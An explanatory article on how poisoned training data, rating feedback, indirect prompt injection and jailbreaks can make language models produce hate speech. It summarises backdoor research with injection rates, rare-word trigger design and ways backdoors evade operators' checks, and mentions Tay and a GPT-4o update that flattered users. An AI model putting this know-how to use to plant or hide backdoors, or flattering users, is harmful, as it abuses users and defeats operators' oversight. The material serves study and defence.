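# How poisoned training data and trigger prompts make language models produce hate speech, and how this is detected

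## How a language model can be made to produce hate speech

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people converse with such a model. These models can produce hate speech, which is language that attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a race, religion or sex. Sometimes this happens by accident, because the model learned from text that contained plenty of hate speech. People can also cause it deliberately by tampering with the data a model learns from, changing the instructions it runs under, or finding a message that gets a hateful reply from an unaltered model. Some tampering leaves a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a certain word, topic or style appears in the input.

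### How text shapes a model

The small pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The software picks one of the likelier ones, appends it, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, write down what that adjustment aims at in a chatbot. Take a context *c*, the last few turns of a conversation, and the reply *r* that followed it in the training data. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

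log p(r | c) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one token of the reply, given the context and the tokens before it, and does not depend on whether the reply is true or decent. If the data pair a certain kind of question with abuse, training makes abuse more probable after that kind of question, just as it makes "You're welcome" more probable after "Thank you". This effect is enough for data poisoning, the deliberate adding or changing of training examples to make the trained model misbehave.

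Developers train a language model in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of raw internet text, most of it low quality. In fine-tuning, it then trains on a much smaller set of example answers written by people. In preference training, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which they would choose, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers rely on the last two stages to curb harmful tendencies left over from pretraining, but those tendencies may survive, and the catalogue lists attacks designed to bring them back.

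After that the weights normally stay fixed, and text influences the model only by being in its context, the material it processes before each reply. The operator of a service supplies a system prompt, standing instructions that precede everything the user writes. The software may then add retrieved text, such as relevant passages from documents or web pages, before the user's message. The model receives all of this as one stream. Vassilev and colleagues point out that data and instructions have no separate channels, so a sentence in a fetched web page can work as a command.

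Some companies repeatedly fine-tune a chatbot on its recent conversations, so its users supply training data. Microsoft had to withdraw its Twitter chatbot Tay after users exploited this.

### Who can interfere, and who is harmed

Poisoned data changes the model's weights, and many kinds of people can supply it. Text that anyone publishes on the web may end up in a pretraining set. Vassilev and colleagues describe a more targeted method. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its content. Contributors to fine-tuning data and annotators who rate answers can poison fewer examples, but these datasets are small, so each example probably has more effect on the model.

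Someone who uploads a finished model has far more control over it than an outsider who sneaks a few poisoned examples past a developer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on such outsiders. The attacker may be the model's builder, who has an ideological motive and can poison as much of the data as they like. An insider at a respectable company could be in much the same position. Model-sharing sites make it practical to distribute a poisoned model. Weeks and colleagues counted more than 2,100 chatbot models that users had uploaded to one such site, Hugging Face, by 2023. A business that adopts one of these models can see little of its history.

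Changed weights harm people who had no part in the tampering. The business that adopts the model has a product that abuses its customers, and members of the group under attack suffer whether or not they use it. Weeks and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot that bullies users who express certain political beliefs, or that becomes violent when users discuss gender or minorities. In a public forum, the attacker can write the trigger themselves instead of waiting for someone to raise the subject, and everyone else can read the reply.

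Anyone who can edit the system prompt, such as the operator, an employee or an intruder, can change a model's instructions without training it. The new text takes effect for every user of the service at once, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, and the effect normally ends when somebody restores the old text. Someone who writes a web page or document can do something similar on a smaller scale by planting a command where a model will retrieve it, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection. The victim is often a user who asked an innocent question.

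An ordinary user has neither kind of access, but can still send an untouched model a special input. Security researchers call this input a jailbreak if it is meant to get round the restrictions on what a model may produce. Older chatbots sometimes produced abusive language without one. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) fed two public chatbots large numbers of real posts and scored the replies for toxicity, a wider category than hate speech that covers rude, abusive or threatening language. With posts from the forum 4chan, about 8% of the replies were toxic. Most of these answered toxic posts, but harmless-looking posts led to 5.21% of the toxic replies from one chatbot and 2.68% from the other. For the first chatbot, that is roughly four in every thousand replies. The team then fine-tuned a small language model to write innocuous questions that bring out toxic answers.

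Other researchers search for such inputs mathematically. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022) describes earlier work on "universal adversarial triggers", strings that make a model produce toxic text with a fairly high success rate. These strings trigger the unwanted behaviour, but nobody planted it and the model has no backdoor.

When a user provokes a model on purpose, it is less clear who is harmed. Weeks and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier measurement studies, where the person who receives the abuse is the one who sought it. The objection has some force for private chats, but less when the user publishes the result or the chatbot replies in a shared conversation. The harmless-looking posts in *Why So Toxic?* also suggest that some people will get toxic replies without seeking them.

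### Hate speech and toxicity

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent or gender. The United Nations notes that international law has no universal definition, and countries differ on what counts as hate speech.

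Experimenters mostly measure toxicity rather than hate speech specifically. Weeks and colleagues count as toxic any language that is harmful to a user, including hate speech, profanity, bullying, threats of violence and sexual harassment. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, uses a classifier called HateBERT but reports the percentage of outputs that are toxic, not the percentage that are hateful. If 60 of 100 replies are toxic, that total does not show how many are hate speech, such as attacks on a religion, and how many are plain insults.

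Such experiments are therefore good evidence of how the attack works, but weaker evidence of how often it would produce hate speech. The training objective is the same whatever the text says, so a method that plants insults should also be able to plant slurs. Weeks and colleagues likewise say that the attacker chooses the type of toxic language. They did not measure hate speech separately, though, and its rate could be higher or lower. Developers may have trained a model harder against slurs than against rudeness. Some hate speech is also polite in tone, and a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores text, may miss it. Experiments that plant a hostile opinion of a politician or a company also show what a backdoor can do, but they are less relevant because such hostility is not in itself hate speech.

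### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

Let h(x) be the probability that a tampered model gives a hateful reply to an input x, and h₀(x) the same probability for the model without the tampering. Write x + t for the same input with the trigger t added. The model has a backdoor if, for most ordinary inputs x,

h(x + t) is high, while h(x) ≈ h₀(x) and h₀(x + t) is low.

The threshold for "high" is a matter of convention. The condition on h₀(x + t) distinguishes a planted trigger from one that somebody merely found, because if the untampered model also produces hate speech when t is added to the prompt, the tampering did not cause it.

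Triggers are broadly either particular tokens, which Das and colleagues call syntactic triggers, or the topic of the text, which they call a semantic trigger. An attacker can't simply add a semantic trigger to an arbitrary question, so the definition needs a small change. For a semantic trigger, h is high for inputs on the chosen topic and stays close to h₀ for all other inputs.

Indiscriminate poisoning raises h(x) for all kinds of inputs, so the attacker cannot choose which users get the bad replies.

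Suppose a public library has a chatbot that answers questions about loans and opening hours, and a prankster wants it to talk like a pirate. He could add pirate answers to the training data after questions of every sort. The trained chatbot might then use pirate slang in perhaps one answer in five, and a librarian who tries fifty questions will almost certainly notice. Or he could add pirate answers only to questions that contain the word "marmalade" and leave the ordinary questions with their ordinary answers. Training on those ordinary pairs keeps pirate slang improbable wherever the word is missing, so the librarian's fifty questions turn up nothing. If he instead added pirate answers to all questions about breakfast, however people phrased them, the trigger would be semantic.

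A rare word such as "marmalade" is a good trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues require a trigger to be rare, because one that appears in normal use will arouse suspicion. An attacker who wants to hurt people for discussing a particular religion has to accept some of that risk, since the trigger must be something those people actually write.

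### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has supplied or altered:

poisoning rate = poisoned examples ÷ all training examples

A poisoning rate depends on what is counted as an example. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) counts rounds of dialogue and also gives the absolute number of poisoned samples. Weeks and colleagues vary an "injection rate", the percentage of conversations in which the attacker places at least one toxic remark. In their backdoor experiments, the attacker makes 40% of the turns toxic in each affected conversation. An injection rate of 30% therefore means that roughly 12% of the training replies are toxic, and the figure rises to 24% if the harmless remarks that carry the trigger are also counted.

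Attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The criterion can be very narrow. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, one target is a counselling chatbot that recommends a specific antidepressant, and the first reply after the trigger counts as a success only if it names such a drug. For abusive language, the usual equivalent is the response toxicity rate, the percentage of inputs to which the model gives a toxic reply. Weeks and colleagues use it throughout, and *Optimus* (2025) uses it to test a defence against the same attacks. In these tables, a "clean" input is one without the trigger, but in their indiscriminate experiments, which have no trigger, Weeks and colleagues use "clean" for inputs that are not themselves toxic.

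A backdoored model's toxicity needs to be measured separately for inputs with and without the trigger. In one experiment, Weeks and colleagues attacked a small chatbot at an injection rate of 30%. It then gave toxic replies to 89.62% of inputs with the trigger and 3.28% of inputs without it. If one message in a thousand contained the trigger, the chatbot would give toxic replies to 3.37% of all messages. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point above the rate for clean inputs, so an operator who watched only the average would miss the backdoor.

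A high success rate on triggered inputs does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor, because a model that insults everybody would also score 100%. Distinguishing the two requires the rate of toxic replies to clean inputs, which also measures how well the attack is hidden. The backdoored chatbot gave toxic replies to 3.28% of clean inputs, or about one in thirty, compared with none when it was not attacked. Users of a busy service would probably notice and report this. Indiscriminate poisoning at the same injection rate was far more visible, producing toxic replies to 21.98% of non-toxic inputs.

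Attackers also have to keep the model useful, or nobody will adopt it. Das and colleagues check this with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Weeks and colleagues use automatic scores for coherence and linguistic quality. The backdoored chatbots' coherence and quality scores did not drop significantly, so their operator would not have noticed a problem from routine quality checks.

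## Chatbots that learn from their users

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that wrote in the style of a teenage girl. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reported that its tweets soon included support for Nazis and insults aimed at women and Black people. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets, then took Tay offline less than 16 hours after the launch. The public record only partly supports the claim, often made by security researchers, that Tay proves users can teach a chatbot to hate.

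### What happened to Tay

Microsoft said little about the cause. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A day later Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft didn't identify the vulnerability or mention retraining on abusive tweets in either statement.

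The idea that Tay learned from its users comes partly from Microsoft's publicity. Tay's website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Later catalogues of attacks present this learning as fact. According to the *case studies page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft helped to draft, Tay used its conversations as training data and users poisoned that data. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a record copied from a similar catalogue, adds that Tay went on to repeat the abuse unprompted to innocent users. Microsoft's involvement makes the first catalogue's account somewhat more credible, but neither entry includes technical evidence.

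A simpler mechanism explains many of the tweets. If a user typed "repeat after me", Tay would repeat whatever followed. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) used posts on 4chan to reconstruct the day. A thread about Tay opened at 11:00, and for hours its members tried to provoke the chatbot but did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a user discovered the command by accident, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions for using it. The blogger calls what followed poisoning, but Tay could repeat a slur on request without learning anything from it.

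Tay also denied the Holocaust when a user asked whether it had happened, without being told to repeat a phrase. Tay could have learned this from users that day, or it could have come from text Microsoft used before the launch. The software might also have stored users' phrases and reused them without changing the model's weights. Weeks and colleagues note that the incident provided little technical information. It is therefore weak evidence about how retraining affects a model, though it is good evidence that hostile users can make a public chatbot spread hate speech within hours.

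### How a user's message becomes a training example

Weeks and colleagues studied the retraining itself, which they call dialog-based learning. The operator stores the chatbot's conversations and periodically cuts them into training examples. In each example, the chatbot learns to produce a user's message from the three turns before it. The operator doesn't train the chatbot to produce its own earlier replies, because that would reinforce its mistakes. After fine-tuning the chatbot on these examples, the operator puts the new version online and starts collecting conversations again.

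Training a chatbot on its users' conversations is much cheaper than repeatedly collecting new conversations between people. Replika, a companion app with more than ten million downloads, trains on users' conversations to personalise its replies.

A chatbot that learns from its users comes to talk like them. Each message a user types becomes an example of how to reply to the message before it. An attacker can poison the chatbot by controlling the user's side of some conversations, even though they can't write the chatbot's replies or change other users' messages.

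The prankster who wants the library chatbot to talk like a pirate asks about opening hours, gets a polite answer, and replies in pirate slang. The operator now has an example in which a polite sentence about opening hours is followed by pirate slang. If the prankster continues, his earlier slang becomes part of the context for his later messages, so the examples also teach the chatbot to answer slang with slang. Weeks and colleagues' indiscriminate attack works this way, with abuse instead of slang.

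To plant a backdoor, the prankster asks an ordinary question containing the word "marmalade", waits for the answer, and then uses pirate slang. The word is still in the last three turns, so the training example links it to the slang. Other users' conversations supply the ordinary examples that keep the backdoor hidden.

A rough calculation shows why the choice of word matters. Let *a* be the number of training examples in which abuse follows the trigger, and *k* the number in which a decent reply follows it. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its data would give

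p(abuse | trigger) = a ÷ (a + k)

If a word appears in 500 poisoned examples and only 20 honest ones, 96% of the examples containing it are poisoned. If it appears in 5,000 honest examples, the share drops to 9%. Real models do more than count examples, but honest examples dilute the effect of poisoned ones in them too. Weeks and colleagues chose their triggers from the rarest words in a standard collection of conversations. Someone who wanted a chatbot to abuse people for mentioning a religion would have to outweigh many decent conversations about that religion.

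### An experiment with two chatbots

Weeks and colleagues attacked two chatbots. They built the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a language model with 140 million parameters (weights) on about 13,000 conversations from websites for English learners. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot, which its developers had fine-tuned on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge, personality and engagement.

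Other chatbots played the users. DD-BART talked to a larger BlenderBot, and the smaller BlenderBot talked to a copy of itself. For each victim, the team generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations, which gave 120,000 training examples. They repeated each experiment five times, fine-tuning the victim on a different random half of the examples.

The injection rate ranged from 1% to 40% of conversations. In the indiscriminate attack, the malicious user was toxic at every turn of the affected conversations. The abuse came from one of three sources:

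- a collection of 1,351 abusive tweets, which the attacker used at random
- a chatbot that the team had trained on toxic Reddit exchanges
- a general language model that the team had instructed to be rude

The trained chatbot was usually the most effective source. At an injection rate of 30%, its abuse led DD-BART to give toxic replies to 21.98% of clean (non-toxic) inputs, compared with 1.52% for the random tweets. Weeks and colleagues think abuse that fits the conversation is easier to learn. If so, an attacker who can generate relevant abuse would be much more dangerous than one who pastes in stock insults.

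BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 7.60% of clean inputs under the same attack. Weeks and colleagues call it more resilient, and it was more resilient than DD-BART, but many of its users would still receive toxic replies. If each reply carried an independent 7.60% risk, someone who sent ten harmless messages would have about a 55% chance of receiving at least one toxic reply, compared with about 92% for DD-BART.

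Toxic inputs were much more likely than other inputs to get toxic replies. At the 30% injection rate, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 60.52% of them and BlenderBot to 40.06%. At 1%, the figures were 9.58% and 4.64%, compared with about 0.6% for both chatbots after training without an attack. The way the attacker builds conversations probably explains much of the difference between toxic and other inputs. The first abusive message in a conversation follows only polite messages, but every later one also has earlier abuse in its context. A small amount of poison therefore mainly affects conversations that are already hostile.

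These rates depend on an automatic toxicity classifier, which the team tuned to avoid false alarms. In tests on Wikipedia comments, 95.8% of the texts it flagged were toxic, but it caught only 65.9% of the toxic ones, so the true rates may be higher. It probably missed a smaller share of the chatbots' toxic replies than of the toxic Wikipedia comments, because the team also used it to select abuse for the poison, and the chatbots would tend to learn the kind of abuse it recognises.

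The backdoor attacks used a single word as the trigger. The team compared varied abuse with more repetitive abuse from a second toxic chatbot. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies to inputs with the trigger, followed by the percentage for clean inputs. Each figure is an average over the five trials.

| Injection rate | DD-BART, varied abuse | BlenderBot, varied abuse | BlenderBot, repetitive abuse |
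|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.34 / 0.00 | 7.44 / 0.08 |
| 5% | 48.80 / 0.52 | 8.06 / 0.18 | 28.40 / 0.38 |
| 10% | 74.82 / 1.30 | 6.48 / 0.34 | 70.58 / 0.56 |
| 20% | 86.04 / 2.36 | 2.50 / 0.32 | 97.20 / 0.48 |
| 30% | 89.62 / 3.28 | 2.18 / 0.36 | 99.50 / 0.58 |
| 40% | 88.84 / 4.84 | 2.36 / 0.56 | 99.88 / 0.56 |

For DD-BART, the backdoor rarely worked at an injection rate of 1% and worked about half the time at 5%. At 10%, the model produced toxic replies in 74.82% of cases with the trigger and 1.30% without it. Raising the rate from 30% to 40% did not make the trigger more reliable, but it increased toxic replies to clean inputs, which made the attack easier to notice.

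Varied abuse hardly worked on BlenderBot, and adding more of it did not help. Repetitive abuse at a 30% poisoning rate raised the triggered rate to 99.50%, while the rate on clean inputs stayed at 0.58%. This backdoor was stronger than the one varied abuse produced in DD-BART and better hidden on clean inputs, but an operator could spot it more easily by looking for repeated phrases in the training data. Results were unstable at lower poisoning rates. At 10%, the triggered rate for repetitive abuse had a standard deviation of almost 15 percentage points across the five trials, so an attacker could not have relied on getting the average result.

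Weeks and colleagues point out that chatbots are harder to backdoor than text classifiers. Earlier attacks on classifiers had succeeded over 99% of the time when 10% of the training data was poisoned. Chatbots are plausibly harder because a classifier only has to learn one wrong label, while a chatbot has to learn how to write abuse. Repetitive poison makes the chatbot's task more like the classifier's, because the chatbot can learn a few stock phrases.

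### Why BlenderBot resisted

Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's resistance comes from its earlier fine-tuning on conversations that display empathy and other good traits. BlenderBot's developers made a similar claim about the effect of such data. The explanation is reasonable, since a model that has already learned strongly to answer friendly messages with friendly replies should be harder to change with new examples.

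The experiment can't confirm it, because the two chatbots differed in many other ways. BlenderBot was almost three times the size of DD-BART and had a different design. In retraining, DD-BART processed 8 examples before each adjustment of its weights and BlenderBot processed 128, so BlenderBot's weights changed one-sixteenth as often. But its learning rate, which scales each adjustment, was seven times as high. BlenderBot's simulated users were also copies of itself, so the unpoisoned part of its training data consisted of replies it was already likely to give, which alone could have kept its behaviour stable.

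A fairer test would fine-tune one copy of a model on empathetic conversations and another on ordinary ones, then attack both in the same way. Whatever protected BlenderBot made varied abuse hard to learn, but it didn't prevent a nearly perfect backdoor when the abuse was repetitive.

The results are also weak evidence of how easily someone could poison a large assistant today. Both chatbots were small and dated even in 2023. Weeks and colleagues could not fine-tune ChatGPT and similar systems, and larger open models cost too much to train. They acknowledge they do not know how the synthetic conversations affected the attacks. Real users change the subject, argue and swear, so an operator's ordinary data would already contain some abuse.

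It is also unclear whether an attacker could take part in enough conversations. On a service with a million conversations between updates, an injection rate of 10% would require 100,000 of them. Automated accounts could hold these conversations, but the operator might notice the accounts, and Weeks and colleagues did not study the detection of fake users. The simulated operator also did not filter the training data in these attacks. In separate tests, toxicity filters removed most of the effect when the attacker did not try to evade them.

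### Poisoning through ratings

Users can also influence a model by rating its replies. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. This gives an attacker less control than writing training replies would, because the model writes the replies and the ratings only affect whether training makes similar ones more or less likely. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such preference data affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than the numerical rewards used in other kinds of training.

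User ratings can still contribute to a change in a major assistant's behaviour, even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added users' ratings as an extra reward signal, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

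OpenAI's account shows that ratings affected a model that everyone used, and that the checks before release could miss a broad change in behaviour, although this was not poisoning and the model did not become hateful. A backdoor would be even harder to catch. But the ratings in this case came from very many people with similar preferences. A small hostile group's ratings would have to compete with those of all the other users and with OpenAI's other reward signals.

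In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could poison a chatbot through feedback. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it produces the false one. A user can only reward a reply the model gives. The random choice makes the false statement appear some of the time, while leaving room for training to make it more likely.

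The training method they mainly used works with the quantity

r(x, y) = log [p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x)]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and p₀(y | x) is the same probability for a fixed reference model. Training increases *r* for replies with a thumbs-up and decreases it for those with a thumbs-down. The attacker hopes the increase will carry over from the contrived prompt to ordinary questions on the same subject.

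In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues used a model with seven billion parameters and 2,000 rated replies, 10% of them poisoned. One attack aimed to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose the false statement rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had added the target question to the prompt. In an experiment with fake financial news, the model gave the false answer 73% of the time after 100 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without poison. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of the total. If that holds at a larger scale, having many honest users would offer less protection than one might expect.

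Poisoned ratings had much less effect on the model's open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time. When the researchers instead put the false replies directly into the training data, 200 examples out of 2,000 were enough to produce the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. An operator who lets users rate replies, but not write them, therefore removes much of the danger, at least for false facts.

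Insecure code was an exception. After the attack with 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something that contradicts its knowledge.

It is unclear which of these cases hate speech resembles more. A model has usually seen plenty of it in pretraining, so the attack would make the model use an ability it already has more often, as with the code. But developers also train assistants specifically to avoid hate speech. Hillel and colleagues did not test hateful replies, and their attack requires the model to produce the unwanted reply before anyone can reward it, so an attacker could not use it to teach slurs to an assistant that reliably refuses to write them. When they asked GPT-5 to make the random choice, it gave the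 false statement 43% of the time, but they did not retrain it and the statement was not hateful.

Other attackers may have more access than an ordinary user. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) credits Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr with first showing that poisoned human feedback could corrupt a reward model, the model that scores replies during preference training. The review adds that the attack may require an impractical amount of poisoned feedback.

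Subtle prejudice may be a more realistic target for attackers than slurs. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), which develops ways to calculate how much damage a dynamic attacker could do, warns that poisoned ratings could make a reward model favour particular demographic groups. An assistant that refuses to write slurs may still occasionally answer slightly less respectfully about one group than about another, and hostile users could reward those answers without needing a jailbreak.

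## Poisoned training data and how much of it is needed

In simulations by Weeks and colleagues, attackers had to join about a tenth of a chatbot's conversations before their backdoors worked most of the time. Nobody could supply a tenth of a large language model's pretraining text, which can run to trillions of tokens. Researchers later planted backdoors with far smaller shares, in one case less than two millionths of the training text. Most of these later backdoors made the model produce something other than hate speech, such as gibberish, so they are only indirect evidence of how much poisoned data a backdoor for hate speech would need.

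### Why a little poison can be enough

Training tries to make log p(r | c), the log-probability of each reply in the data, as large as possible. Equivalently, it lowers the loss, −log p(r | c), averaged over all the examples. If an attacker has supplied a share ε of them, the average is

L = (1 − ε) · C + ε · P

where *C* is the average loss on clean examples and *P* the average loss on poisoned ones. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, the clean term has about 4,000 times the weight of the poisoned term. It would swamp the poison if lowering one always raised the other. But most clean examples have no bearing on what should follow the trigger. Let *q* be the share of clean examples that contain it. The clean term then splits into two parts:

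C = (1 − q) · C₀ + q · C₁

Here *C₀* is the loss on clean examples without the trigger and *C₁* the loss on those with it. Only *C₁* conflicts with the poison, because only those examples pair the trigger with a decent reply. A model flexible enough to treat triggered inputs separately reaches the lowest total loss when

p(abuse | trigger) = ε ÷ [ε + (1 − ε)q]

This is the earlier frequency formula, a ÷ (a + k), written in terms of shares. If no clean example contains the trigger, *q* is zero and the probability is 1, however small ε is.

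Adding clean data dilutes a common trigger much more than a rare one. If the library's training data grows tenfold while the prankster adds nothing, and "marmalade" never appears in honest questions, there is still no example that pairs the word with a normal answer. If he had chosen "book", the number of honest examples containing that word would also have grown tenfold, and he would need ten times as many pirate answers to keep the same odds.

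A rare trigger is also hard to notice. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves this for models that classify molecules, and the reasoning applies equally to text:

error with backdoor ≤ error without it + P(trigger is present and the attacker's answer is wrong)

Both error rates are for clean data. If the trigger appears in one clean input in a million, the backdoor adds at most one error per million inputs. The proof assumes a perfect backdoor that changes nothing when the trigger is absent. Real models use the same weights for all inputs, so poisoning can also affect replies to ordinary prompts, as it did in Weeks and colleagues' chatbots. For the same reason, training on clean data can gradually remove a backdoor.

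Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn the backdoor, yet learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. Without the clean examples, the training data doesn't show which feature of the input predicts the bad behaviour. The prankster's examples might all contain "marmalade", but they are also all questions to a library, so either feature could predict pirate slang. Adding ordinary library questions with ordinary answers leaves "marmalade" as the only feature that does.

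### Poison in the pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in the pretraining data still has an effect after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. The team then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied preference training. They tested four attacks separately:

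| What the poison taught | Trigger | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with random characters | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of replies to inputs with the trigger |
| Repeat the preceding text, which may include private instructions | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |
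| Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The gibberish attack also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests is the closest of the four to hate speech, and it failed. In one test, Zhang and colleagues asked their largest model for a xenophobic speech and added the trigger, but the model produced repetitive, meaningless phrases. They suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex pattern because they had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset.

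The safety training may also have removed this backdoor more directly than the others. It included many harmful requests with safe answers, and attaching the trigger to a harmful request barely changes the input, so the model could easily have carried over its safe behaviour. Nothing in the later training dealt so directly with strings of random characters. If this explanation is right, hateful backdoors would be harder to preserve than gibberish ones, because developers already train their models against hateful requests.

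An attacker could plausibly supply 0.1% of a pretraining dataset. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making edits just before the site's regular snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, the open model they copied, so such edits could affect about 0.27% of that data. Openly hateful edits would probably attract attention sooner than a false statement about a river's length, but the hateful edits would only have to last until the snapshot was taken.

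### Poison in instructions and preferences

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked a later stage, in which a model trains on many tasks written as instructions, such as "translate this" or "is this comment abusive?". They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten classification datasets, using about 500 examples from each. The trigger was the name of a film character. The poisoned examples were negative or abusive texts that contained the name and were labelled positive or harmless.

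With 100 poisoned examples, a model of 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the character's name. The team tested it on 13 tasks that had not appeared in training, nine of which involved detecting hate speech, attacks on people's identity and similar abuse. The backdoor made the model call hateful comments harmless if they mentioned the character, but it did not make the model write hate speech. This would help someone spread hate speech on a site that used the model as a moderator.

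The 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of this small dataset, and the model was trained on the full dataset ten times, so it processed poisoned examples about 1,000 times. After only two passes, the misclassification rate was 21.4%. These results don't show that a model trained on millions of instructions would be equally vulnerable to 100 poisoned ones seen once each.

To choose effective examples, Wan and colleagues considered a simple classifier that adds up one weight for each word or phrase. When it trains on a poisoned example, it changes the trigger's weight in proportion to

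n × (1 − p)

where *n* is the number of times the trigger appears and *p* is the probability the classifier already gives to the attacker's label. An example that the classifier already labels as the attacker wants has little effect, while a surprising one has a large effect. Language models are far more complicated, but examples chosen by this rule worked on them too. It helps to explain why the first few poisoned examples can matter so much, since an abusive or nonsensical reply to an ordinary question is very surprising.

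The variety of the poisoned examples also mattered. In another experiment, the team tried to make the model fail at every kind of task when the trigger appeared. The attack often reduced its answers to a character or two. When 756 poisoned examples were confined to two training tasks, adding the trigger lowered performance on new tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When the team spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, the drop was 42.9 to 46.0 points. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to be hateful in all kinds of conversations might likewise need varied examples as well as enough of them.

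*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models against an attacker who altered the comparisons between replies used in preference training. One attack added a trigger to the prompt and rewrote the preferred reply to mention a company, a politician or immigration. The mentions did not have to be hostile. When the attacker poisoned 3% of the data, the trigger raised the average frequency of these mentions by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by more than 80 points in the most vulnerable.

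Fu and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate *r* from 0.01% to 5% and fitted an equation to the frequency *f* of the mentions. For one model with 14 billion parameters and the name of a car company, they obtained

log f = 153.99r − 7.36

They call this a log-linear relation because the logarithm of the frequency rises in a straight line with the poisoning rate. If they used the natural logarithm, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about 4.7.

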